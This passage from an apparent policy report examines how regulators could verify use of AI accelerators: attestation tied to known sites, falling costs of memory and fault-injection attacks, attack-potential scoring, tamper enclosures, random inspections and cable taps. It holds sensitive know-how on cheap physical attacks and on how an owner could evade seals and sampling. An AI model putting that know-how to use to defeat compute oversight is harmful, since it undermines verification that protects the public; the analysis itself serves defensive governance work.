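Encryption alone is not enough, since all four memory attacks worked on encrypted memory. A system's resistance to attacks like DDRop depends on whether it also detects missing or outdated data. The rack's attestation would still depend on secret keys and start-up code in individual chips, which an owner can attack with the fault-injection methods that broke other chips. VentureBeat itself cautions that hardware confidentiality won't stop a determined adversary without other measures.

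### Binding chips to known sites

Several groups accept that current hardware can't withstand an owner with an interposer, so they are trying to prove that a machine is in a building where nobody would use one. Ordinary attestation can't show this because it covers what software a machine is running, but not where the machine is or who has physical possession of it.

Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that records what a server loads at start-up, to the processor's attestation. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres. A verifier compares the TPM's measurements with those in the attestation, and a mismatch exposes an attempt to combine reports from different machines. The researchers built a version for Intel TDX on Google's cloud and proved, within a formal model, that it holds even if the host's software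 is malicious. It doesn't yet work with AMD processors, which lack some of the necessary measurements.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method, in which the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identity number, and the verifier checks that the number in the attestation matches. The check took about five milliseconds in tests, compared with 300 to 550 for a TPM report, although either would be fast enough for a regulator who wants hourly reports. The organisation can also withdraw the certificate immediately if it sells the machine or discovers a compromise.

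Matching identities protects against stolen keys. A key taken from a processor in somebody's garage carries that processor's identity, which no trusted organisation has certified. But both schemes assume that nobody can physically attack the certified machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own hardware and makes the organisation responsible for that hardware's physical security.

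That assumption is reasonable when a developer rents chips from an independent cloud company, because the cloud company can certify the machines and has little reason to help a customer cheat. It fails when the developer owns the data centre, as Google and Meta do, because the certificate would come from the company under suspicion. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a related system in which the owner signs for its own machines, have the same limitation.

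The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project despite its name, comes closer to what a regulator would need. Several independent organisations jointly keep a public register of processors and their locations. Members can witness a machine in person as part of registration, and adding one requires a majority vote. Sakurai criticises the procedure as expensive, which is a fair objection for a company that wants a quick check on its own servers. For a regulator, the outsider's visit is the most valuable part, but it only establishes where the machine was and who had it that day. The regulator would still need a way to tell whether anyone had moved or opened the server since.

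## Has attacking hardware become cheaper?

The equipment for some physical attacks has become much cheaper. A set-up for tapping a server's memory cost about $170,000 according to a 2020 paper, but by October 2025 researchers had built one for under $1,000. Equipment is only part of the cost of an attack, though, and researchers seldom publish figures for the rest.

Finding an attack takes skilled people's time and usually ruins some chips, and equipping a laboratory means buying or renting tools. These initial costs are mostly the same for one chip or thousands. Repeating a known attack takes more time and materials for each extra chip, and every attempt risks destroying the chip or alerting somebody. These burdens matter most to someone who wants to unlock a whole data centre.

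### How evaluators score an attack

Laboratories that evaluate smart cards under Common Criteria use a points system called attack potential to compare attacks that differ in all these respects. More points mean a harder attack. The rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Evaluators score each attack twice, once for "identification", which covers creating the attack and showing that it works, and once for "exploitation", which covers repeating it on another chip of the same design. For exploitation, they assume that a different person repeats the attack by following written instructions.

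| Factor | Range | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | Layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public to known by only a few people | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Access to samples | Under 10 chips to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | None to several kinds of rare or custom-made tool | 0–7 | 0–8 |

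Needing special test samples, such as chips that let the attacker bypass some protections, can add up to nine points to the score for finding an attack. The number of points depends on how tightly the manufacturer controls those samples.

The equipment score depends mainly on purchase price. Tools up to €10,000 count as standard, tools between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised, and anything more expensive as bespoke. A voltage-glitching workstation counts as standard, while electromagnetic and high-end laser workstations count as specialised.

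Evaluators add the scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. If the total is under 16 points, the chip gets no rating. The chip counts as resistant to attackers with "basic" potential at 16 to 20 points, "enhanced-basic" at 21 to 24, "moderate" at 25 to 30 and "high" at 31 or more.

Suppose an expert spends over a month finding an attack, using specialised equipment, a few chips and public information. Finding the attack scores 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, or 13 in all. A proficient person can then repeat it in a few hours on similar equipment, which adds 3 points for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 22 puts the chip in the enhanced-basic class. If somebody designs a €5,000 version of the equipment, the total falls to 18 and the chip drops to the basic class.

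If the attack reveals a master key that every chip shares, repeating it earns no points, because the instructions can include the key. The total is then 13, which is too low for any rating. On this scale, a shared secret lowers the score more than cheap tools do.

Part of the scheme suits accelerators well, because it assumes that the attacker can buy samples and study them without a time limit, as the owner of an accelerator could. Other parts fit less well. Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a chip, but a state could spend years. The points for samples depend on how many the attacker needs, even though 100 accelerators cost millions of dollars and 100 smart cards cost very little. The scheme also has no points for the risk of discovery.

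ENISA notes that the tables will need revising from time to time, partly because tools become cheaper and easier to get. Recent prices suggest how much cheaper the tools have become.

### What the published figures cover

| Attack or tool | Date | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping server memory, earlier estimate | 2020 | About $170,000 | Equipment |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under $50 | Interposer for DDR4 memory |
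| WireTap | September 2025 | About $1,000 | Set-up for DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Set-up for DDR5 memory, with second-hand equipment |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Interposer for DDR5 memory |
| First optical fault attack | 2002 | $38 | Flashgun and laser pointer |
| RayV Lite | August 2024 | $500 | Home-built laser system |
| Laser attack on the revised RP2350 | September 2026 | About $250,000 | Laboratory equipment |
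| Ion-beam reading of RP2350 fuses | March 2025 | $400–600 an hour | Renting the machine and its operator |
| GlitchLab | September 2026 | 2 to 142 seconds | Search for a working voltage fault |

The price of memory attacks fell the most, but tools did not become 170 times cheaper in five years. Much of the fall came from showing that old, second-hand equipment was good enough. Chuang and colleagues, who developed TEE.fail, call the earlier figure "vastly overestimated". They also point out that projects relying on protected memory had often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. Those projects were relying on the high price as a safeguard, which they lost once somebody tried a cheaper method.

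Battering RAM cost even less. Its developers, quoted in The Hacker News, call it a "simple, $50 interposer". Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) on memory attacks gives a range of $50–1,000 for the two, and WireTap's set-up is at the top of that range. Battering RAM also needs only brief access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, its developers think the people who could get that access include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, police and anyone who handles the memory modules before delivery. Unlike the server's owner, these people would have to get in and out unnoticed.

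Newer memory made the attack harder for a while. DDR5 blocks the method that Battering RAM used on DDR4, although Battering RAM's developers expected a more advanced interposer to work. About a year later, DDRop succeeded on DDR5 by a different method. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) puts the price of DDRop's interposer at under $200. The move to DDR5 therefore raised the price of the parts about fourfold, but they still cost very little compared with a server. The extra working time probably cost the researchers far more, but they gave no figure for it.

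The DDRop team also said it was releasing its board designs and code. Publication helps defenders test their systems, but it also spares later attackers much of the effort and expense of finding the attack. Common Criteria's separate scoring scheme for larger devices with protective enclosures makes a similar point about expertise. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), an attacker normally needs skill to use equipment effectively, but needs less once other people create easy-to-use tools and distribute them freely.

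These prices can't be used to estimate the cost of attacking an accelerator's own memory, because that memory is inside the chip package, where interposers for server memory modules don't fit.

### Cheap lasers and expensive ones

Laser prices are harder to interpret because cheap versions have existed from the start. According to Liu and colleagues, the first optical attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer to cause random faults. Spending more buys precision, up to a million-dollar X-ray beam that they say could target a single transistor.

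Ledger Donjon's *Mounting a low-cost laser bench* (2022) explains that most of a laser bench's cost comes from the optics, especially the microscope lenses, and from precise positioning. The laboratory already had a high-end bench and designed a cheaper one for work that needed less accuracy.

Hobbyists can now build something similar. TechSpot reported in 2024 that two researchers at the security firm NetSPI had designed a $500 laser system called RayV Lite. One of them said they were "not discovering anything new", only making the technique affordable at home. NetSPI's *How RayV Lite is Democratizing Laser Fault Injection* (2025) describes the design as open-source and says the firm wants people to treat physical attacks as practical rather than hypothetical. The Finnish firm Fraktal has released another design that costs $550 or less to build. In *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source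 Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*, the firm compares it with laboratory equipment worth hundreds of thousands of euros.

The RP2350 is a rare case in which people attacked versions of the same chip with both cheap and expensive lasers. Kévin Courdesses broke the original's security with a home-built laser system, after which Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of how costly and complex laser attacks are. Ledger Donjon attacked the revised chip with $250,000 of equipment, but this doesn't show that the revision made attacks that much more expensive, because the two attacks exploited different weaknesses and Ledger Donjon used a laboratory it already had. Some of the equipment was also used to find the right spot on the chip, and someone repeating the attack from a good description might not need that part. This is why the Common Criteria scheme scores repeating an attack separately.

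Other methods fall between these extremes. Liu and colleagues collected prices of $50–600 for voltage and clock glitching equipment and $4,000 to over $10,000 for electromagnetic pulse equipment. Nearly all of the equipment costs less than one data-centre accelerator.

Ion beams remain expensive to buy, but attackers can rent them. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) on the RP2350 gives a price of $400–600 an hour, including an operator, and several days of work for each chip. Three eight-hour days would cost between $9,600 and $14,400. Because this cost recurs for every chip, renting suits an attacker who needs one secret from one chip, but not one who has to attack thousands.

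### Faster searching

To make a voltage glitch work, an attacker has to find the right combination of strength, duration and timing. Most combinations either do nothing or crash the chip, so the search can take many attempts. The attack on the Xbox One took millions of restarts.

*GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) automated this search with two machine-learning methods that learn from every attempt, including the failures. On three boards of the same model, each with a small processor, the researchers tried to corrupt an encryption, get a wrong password accepted and make a program leave a loop early. They work for Keysight, which makes the equipment and develops GlitchLab as a commercial product, so they have an interest in good results.

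Both methods succeeded in all ten runs on each task. The faster one took a median of 2.2 seconds on the loop, 2.7 seconds on the encryption and 34 seconds on the password. The slower one took up to 142 seconds, but was much better at repeating a working fault once it had found one. On the encryption, 60% of its attempts produced the desired fault, compared with 6% for the faster method and 0.15% for random guessing. An older optimisation method took nearly an hour to find its first fault on the encryption, and neither of the two older methods tested got past the password within 5,000 attempts.

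The comparison overstates the advantage of the new methods because they started with a narrow time window to search, while the older ones had to search a range ten to a hundred times wider. The published times exclude the work of narrowing the window. When the faster method had to start from the full range on the encryption task, it needed about 600 attempts instead of the usual 25. At the same pace, that would still take only about a minute.

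A larger omission is the work that comes before the search. The paper assumes that the attacker has already found a way to disturb the chip's power supply and knows which operation to disturb. Marius Muench, who won one of the RP2350 prizes with a voltage glitch, described his attack to Raspberry Pi as a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. GlitchLab could shorten one stage of such a project, but its results don't show that the whole project would take seconds. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show whether the methods would transfer to other chip models, commercial firmware or other kinds of fault injection.

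### Does AI lower the skill required?

Machine learning has helped with fault injection for some years. Liu and colleagues mention tools that learn how to glitch a clock signal and algorithms that choose where to place an electromagnetic probe. These tools save experts time, but there is little public evidence on whether general AI models let people without expert training carry out physical attacks.

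GlitchLab reports one small test in which the language model Grok 4.6 used statistics from measurements of a chip's power use to rank the moments when the encryption might be running. Its rankings led to the right moment after 18 attempts on one set of measurements and 84 on another, compared with 129 and 205 for the usual statistical ranking. That saved 111 and 121 attempts, or about 13 seconds each time if attempts took as long as in the main encryption tests. The saving would matter more on a chip that restarts slowly or locks after a few failures. But the test used one prompt, two sets of measurements and a bench that experts had already built, so it can't show whether a novice could have carried out the rest of the attack.

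AI may help more with the software analysis in a physical attack than with the physical work. Keysight describes how Courdesses found his target by studying the RP2350's permanent start-up code. A model good at finding flaws in programs could plausibly find decisions worth attacking in code like that. This would reduce the cost of finding an attack, if the attacker can get the code. The attacker would still have to do the physical work, such as opening the chip's package without breaking the chip and keeping a laser in focus.

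The Common Criteria definitions of expertise give a rough idea of how much such help could matter. A proficient attacker can follow detailed procedures, while an expert can invent new attacks or adapt old ones to a new target. The attack in the earlier example took an expert to find. If an AI model let a proficient person find it in the same time, the total would drop from 22 points to 19, and the chip would again fall from enhanced-basic to basic.

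Researchers could test whether AI lowers the cost of finding physical attacks by giving people of similar skill the same chip and equipment, letting half of them use an AI model, and comparing how many in each group succeed and how many chips they ruin. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to plan for AI to lower the cost, but there is little basis for saying by how much.

### Why the lowest price is misleading

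Parts lists leave out labour, and for a new attack the parts may be one of the smallest items in the budget. If a skilled researcher costs an employer $200,000 a year, three months of work costs $50,000, which is 250 times the price of DDRop's interposer.

Successful attacks are also more likely to be published than failed ones, and known failures such as Raspberry Pi's second contest are rare. Researchers who break a chip with a $500 laser have good reason to put the price in the headline. The table therefore over-represents the cheapest successes, and a typical attacker should expect to pay more than the prices listed. This bias matters less for repeating an attack than for finding one, because an attacker can copy the cheapest success once its details are public.

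The attacks also had different goals. Some only read secrets from memory, while others changed data or restored access to a locked chip. The price of one therefore can't be used as an estimate for another, and none of the figures in the table is for running an accelerator without its required licence.

Newer chips may cost more to attack. Liu and colleagues describe 2016 laser experiments that could change single bits on 45-nanometre chips, but with limitations that did not apply at 90 nanometres. Accelerators use much finer processes, so a cheap laser that works on a simple microcontroller may be too imprecise for them. However, electromagnetic pulses have defeated a 4-nanometre phone chip.

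Attacks by criminals might be better evidence of cost, since criminals have to pay for their own labour and mistakes. But when TEE.fail's developers announced it, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory, though an owner who quietly attacked their own servers would be hard to notice.

### A hundred chips or ten thousand

Whether an attack is cheap depends on how many chips the attacker needs. If F is the fixed cost of finding the attack and equipping a laboratory, and c is the cost of each chip, then unlocking n chips costs

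F + c × n.

In a hypothetical example, a chip-by-chip attack on an accelerator costs $1 million to develop and then $10,000 per chip, about the price of renting an ion beam for three days. A mass attack on the same accelerator costs $10 million to develop and then $10 per chip.

| Chips | Chip-by-chip attack | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 million | $10 million |
| 10,000 | $101 million | $10.1 million |
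| 100,000 | $1,001 million | $11 million |

The chip-by-chip attack is five times cheaper for 100 chips and ten times dearer for 10,000. The two cost the same at

(10,000,000 − 1,000,000) / (10,000 − 10) ≈ 901 chips.

Someone who wants to extract a single secret would choose the chip-by-chip attack, and a small company that wants a few dozen unlicensed accelerators might too. A state that wants to train a frontier model would choose the mass attack, because the extra $9 million would be small compared with the price of the chips. A regulator worried mainly about large clusters should therefore pay more attention to the cost per chip than to the cost of the first successful attack.

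Some attacks could plausibly cost $10 a chip. WireTap obtained a signing key from a server in under 45 minutes. If a technician costs $100 an hour and each server holds eight GPUs, that is about $9 of labour per GPU. The $1,000 set-up adds little to this because the technician can reuse it. WireTap steals a host processor's key and doesn't unlock a GPU, but it shows how a physical attack can become cheap to repeat even though somebody has to visit every machine.

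Ruined chips can change these totals considerably. If an attack destroys a share q of the chips, and each chip is worth V, the cost of each working, unlocked chip is

(c + qV) / (1 − q).

Suppose an accelerator is worth $30,000. If the chip-by-chip attack destroys one in five chips, its cost per unlocked chip doubles from $10,000 to $20,000. If the mass attack destroys only one in a hundred, its cost per unlocked chip rises from $10 to about $313. The mass attack is still much cheaper, but nearly all of its cost now comes from destroyed chips. A design that makes attacks more likely to destroy the chip could therefore deter mass attacks, although it would also increase the damage from false alarms.

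The risk of discovery also grows with the number of chips attacked. If attacking each chip carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, attacking 100 chips carries a risk of about 10%, and attacking 10,000 makes discovery almost certain. For an attacker who has to stay hidden, this risk could be the largest obstacle.

### Which costs have fallen

Equipment for attacks on server memory and for basic laser work has clearly become cheaper. Regulators should no longer count equipment prices as a serious barrier, since anyone who can afford an accelerator can afford most of the tools in the table. Search time has probably fallen too, although the best evidence comes from test boards far simpler than an accelerator.

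There are no public figures for the costs that matter most to a governance mechanism: the labour needed to find a new attack on an accelerator, the number of chips it would ruin and the cost of repeating it on the next chip. Manufacturers could supply some of these figures by having an independent laboratory attack the licence checker before sale and publishing separate scores for finding and repeating each attack. A combined score can be high for an attack that was very hard to find but takes minutes to repeat, which is the most dangerous kind for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

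## What do seals, enclosures and inspections add?

A barrier around a chip can slow an attacker, leave evidence of the attack or destroy what the attacker wants. Each of these makes each chip harder or riskier to attack, though none repairs weaknesses inside the chip. Banks have used such barriers to protect secret keys for decades, with good results. Accelerators are harder to protect this way because they run hot, break down often and exchange huge amounts of data with other machines.

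### Seals, meshes and erased keys

A seal lets an inspector detect entry but doesn't prevent it, so it has to be hard to repair or copy. One approach uses a random pattern, such as scattered reflective particles. The inspector photographs the pattern when applying the seal and compares it with the photograph on later visits.

Researchers who test ordinary seals have a low opinion of them. Johnston and Garcia studied 94 kinds at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) concluded that the seals used for cargo, warehouses and factories don't detect tampering reliably. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide it. The researchers proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret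 from the start and erase it when opened, so an attacker would have to recreate the secret to hide the tampering.

An electronic enclosure can detect a break-in as it happens. Its walls contain a mesh of fine conductors, and a circuit inside monitors the mesh for changes caused by cutting or drilling. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains that the usual measurements of resistance or capacitance are hard to make both sensitive and free of errors. In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (2025), Götte and Scheuermann instead send a sharp pulse into the mesh and record the echoes, which form a fingerprint of that particular mesh. Their prototype cost less than €10 in parts and detected every attack they tried, although other attackers may try different ones.

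Good meshes may therefore be affordable, but many existing ones are fairly crude. *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild* (jaseg, 2026), a survey of about 30 devices, found that most use ordinary circuit-board processes with features half a millimetre wide or larger.

Once the enclosure detects an intrusion, it can erase the device's secrets. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the GPU needs to start. The sensors need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the device before opening it. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a battery by deriving the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes these variations, so the device can no longer reconstruct its key.

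Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out two limits of this approach in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Reconstructing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks without active sensors. If the lost key only unlocks firmware that all the accelerators share, an attacker who gets a copy of that firmware from a dishonest employee can restart every disabled chip.

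### What banks learned

A hardware security module is a small computer in a protective case that stores keys and does cryptographic work, such as checking the PINs of bank cards. In early modules, opening the lid cut the power to the key memory. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that maintenance engineers became difficult to defend against because they could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers responded by moving the batteries and other serviceable parts outside the sealed core. Penetrating the core of such a module permanently destroys the module.

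The IBM 4758, the leading module of the early 2000s, was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of the US government's standard. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000–2005 attacking it but, he writes, "never figured out how to attack the hardware".

They got around the hardware through the module's banking software, which accepted sequences of commands that made it leak PINs or keys. In 2019, two other researchers took over a different manufacturer's module through a software flaw and could download all its secrets. An enclosure doesn't protect against commands that arrive through the device's normal connection, so a sealed licence checker would still need very simple, carefully tested software.

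The current version of the government standard is FIPS 140-3. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) describes four increasing levels of security. The table gives the physical requirements as summarised by the testing company atsec (2019).

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows evidence of tampering |
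| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, a response when somebody opens a cover or door, and protection against direct probing |
| 4 | A sensing envelope that responds to intrusion, protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme temperatures, and measures against fault injection |

The level at which a device is certified matters more than the fact that it has a certificate. Anderson describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4 in the earlier versions of the standard, and says experts could often break level 3 devices easily. Few products reach level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public report that any of them had been broken.

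The IBM 4770, a plug-in card, is one level 4 product. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates it under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, with an expiry date of 21 September 2026. All FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on that date, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*. The move doesn't make the card weaker, but a regulator writing rules now should ask for level 4 under FIPS 140-3.

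### Enclosing an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne's study is part of a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in which a small processor checks how an accelerator is used and a secure enclosure surrounds both. The company TamperSec is also developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job notice by jonathan h.

The most obvious difference between protecting an AI accelerator and protecting a bank's module is heat. A bank's module can sit in a solid block of epoxy, but NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the protective wall lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that transfers its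 heat at the wall.

Radio sensors could monitor a larger space than a mesh can easily cover. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a system that monitors how radio waves travel inside a server's metal case. Under ideal conditions, it detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres inside the case. Fans and changing temperatures would probably make detection harder in a working data centre.

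Repairs may be a bigger obstacle than heat. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around each chip. But opening one gives access to every chip inside, whether the person opening it is an attacker or an engineer replacing a broken part. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had about one hardware interruption per 106,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a sealed accelerator would have one every 12 years, but a sealed rack of 72 would have about six a year. Restarting the system would clear some of these, while others would require a new part.

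A manufacturer could put spare accelerators in the rack and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks better than Google's grid-shaped networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Without spares, engineers would have to open and reseal the enclosure under supervision to replace a broken accelerator. Anderson doubts that a poorly paid guard can tell whether a specialist is repairing a machine or sabotaging it.

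### When the alarm is wrong

Vibration, power surges and radio interference can cause false alarms, but Anderson considers temperature the worst problem. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, cold enough to set off some modules' defences. His team bought modules on eBay that had erased themselves before they arrived.

If each false alarm permanently disabled a chip, even one false alarm per chip every ten years would cost the owner of 100,000 accelerators $300 million a year in replacements, at $30,000 each. Reducing the loss to 100 chips a year would require no more than one false alarm per chip every thousand years, or about 114 failures per billion hours (FIT). Car makers meet similar limits for random hardware failures, but a tamper sensor must also not be triggered by any harmless disturbance in the building.

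The right response therefore depends on what the mechanism is for. For a reporting mechanism, erasing the signing key may be enough, because the chip can no longer sign reports and the regulator can investigate why they stopped. The manufacturer could later inspect the chip and install a new key. But erasing the key doesn't stop the chip from computing. Petrie and Aarne argue that a guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules.

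Mehmet (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, presented tests of the most drastic tamper response, destroying the chip with explosives, at the BSides security conference in Las Vegas. The explosives destroyed an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU in some set-ups but left the chip intact in others. The tests didn't include a tamper sensor, so they don't show whether a complete system would detonate in time and only when it should.

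Such devices would also need permits, trained staff, approved transport and safe disposal. Mehmet proposes certified containment so that people could handle them without a licence, but nobody has yet shown that this works. With thousands of devices in one building, even a very low rate of false alarms could endanger technicians. Permanently disabling the chip electrically would be much easier to justify, although the most thorough version must be designed into the chip from the start.

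### Inspecting 300 chips out of 100,000

Tamper evidence avoids most of these problems, because a false alarm leads to an investigation rather than a dead chip. Anderson similarly suggests in *Security Printing and Seals* that tamper-evident identity cards may be more realistic than tamper-proof ones. Inspectors also don't have to examine every chip.

Suppose that an owner has altered a share p of the chips, and that an inspection detects an altered chip with probability d. If inspectors choose n chips at random from a large fleet, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

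1 − (1 − pd)^n.

If the owner has altered 1% of 100,000 chips and inspections never miss, checking 300 gives

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If each inspection misses half the alterations, the chance falls to

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%.

Inspectors would then need to check about 600 chips to get back to 95%. The rule of thumb for 95% is 3/(pd) chips. The required sample depends heavily on how many of the chips were altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

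| Chips altered, out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find one | If inspections miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% |

Random inspection therefore works well against an owner who has to alter thousands of chips to gain anything, but badly when a handful is enough, for example to connect clusters meant to stay separate. Even with a perfect test, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered ones.

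Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites a rule from cryptography for when this deters an owner who wants to stay hidden. The chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught must exceed the gain from cheating. The loss must therefore be at least 1.3 times the gain if the chance of detection is 78%, and about seven times the gain if it is 14%.

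The 78% figure holds only if misses happen by chance. An owner who knows which alterations the test can't detect will use only those, and then examining more chips or making more visits won't help. The inspectors also need a complete register of chips, a free choice of which to examine, and access to them before the owner can swap them.

False accusations are a problem too. If a test wrongly flags one intact chip in 200, an owner who has altered nothing has a 78% chance of being flagged at least once in 300 inspections. That equals the chance of catching the cheat in the example. Inspectors would need a slower, more reliable second test before accusing anyone.

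Even a perfect inspection finds tampering only after it has happened, so an altered chip can run until the next visit. Tamper evidence is the better choice for owners who need to stay in good standing, such as cloud companies and treaty members. Against an openly hostile owner, only a mechanism that stops the chip has any effect. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they couldn't estimate the cost per additional device.

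### Chips altered before delivery

A seal preserves whatever was inside when somebody applied it, including any backdoor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training through logs kept on the chip, acknowledges that a supply-chain attack could let a state secretly disable or fake the logs. It does not solve the general problem, but it recommends open-source roots of trust so that countries that distrust each other can check the design for backdoors.

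Checking the design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing the images with the published design. This can involve taking the chips apart layer by layer, which destroys them. Destroying 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the value of a 100,000-chip cluster. If an attacker changed the pattern that the factory uses to make every chip, examining one chip could be enough to reveal the change.

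The bigger difficulty is recognising the change. Cankaya describes a demonstrated backdoor that alters only the trace impurities that control how transistors behave. It adds no circuitry and doesn't change the layout, so inspectors will almost certainly miss it even with an electron microscope.

Electrical tests are quicker and leave the chip usable. The method in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) measures a chip's power use and uses a machine-learning model to look for unusual behaviour. The paper, funded by the US Department of Defense, describes a general trade-off between thoroughness and speed, with thorough methods too slow to screen large deliveries. A fast test could catch counterfeits but might miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

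Because no single method is enough, Ilhan and colleagues at Oxford propose combining several and matching the level of assurance to how critical each chip is. For a licensed accelerator, this could mean imaging many samples of the security module and using faster tests on less important parts. They also want neutral third parties to do the verification, and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it would give only partial assurance about the most critical chips, and rival states would still have to agree on which parties are neutral.

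### Watching the cables instead of the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that security problems are especially severe when the same chip both runs a workload and verifies it. Improving security could require redesigning the accelerator or replacing millions already in use. Verification could instead be done in separate equipment.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap calculates hashes (short fingerprints) of the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the owner must submit the corresponding data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner has changed the data, the hashes won't match.

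Each side also needs to know that the other isn't using its equipment to cheat. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, copies the light leaving the tap, so the owner can see everything the verifier receives and recalculate the hashes. Both sides can examine the splitter because it has no chip that could hide anything. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

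Cankaya's *System Overview*, published in 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, extends this into a complete system that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The design is an untested working draft. The owner submits the sampled data to an isolated room inside the data centre, where each side's own computers repeat the AI computation and check it against the rules. The result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

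This design removes the need for a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Under this design, each side instead has to trust its own processors, the splitters, the cabling and the people who guard them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that the taps have to intercept all or almost all communication, so a single hidden cable or radio link could make them useless. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter and of everyone who enters, with seals and PUFs only as extra layers.

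Companies may build some of this physical security anyway. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI models from theft, calls for secure rooms, entrances that stop one person from following another in, and shielded racks. But the guards in such a building normally work for the owner. For verification, at least some guards would have to answer to the other side, and the owner would have to accept them near its most valuable secrets.

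Taps on a data centre's outside links also can't prevent a secret computation. They make it hard to get the results out unnoticed, which is less useful if the owner can use the results inside the building. The proposal doesn't cover secret data centres.

Random faults also complicate the checks. At the rate ByteDance measured, 100,000 GPUs would have about 1.2 incidents of silent data corruption a day. A verifier that repeated 1% of the work could expect to find an error caused by a random fault roughly every 80 days. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, but if it excused them all as faults, cheats could easily escape blame. Cankaya wants both sides to measure error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate errors, but leaves the details open.

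Guarding taps is still easier than protecting the inside of every accelerator, and a tap that stops sending hashes is easy to notice. But taps only report, so a government that abandons the agreement can disconnect them, send the guards home and keep using the chips.

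## Would an on-chip interlock or off-switch hold?

Nobody has published a physical attack test of an off-switch built for accelerators, so the case for these designs still rests on argument. The most detailed public proposals, from James Petrie and his co-authors, are to add a licence check to existing firmware, place a separate processor on the accelerator's data path, and build thousands of small locks into the chip. The firmware check could be ready soonest but is the easiest to attack.

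### A licence in the firmware

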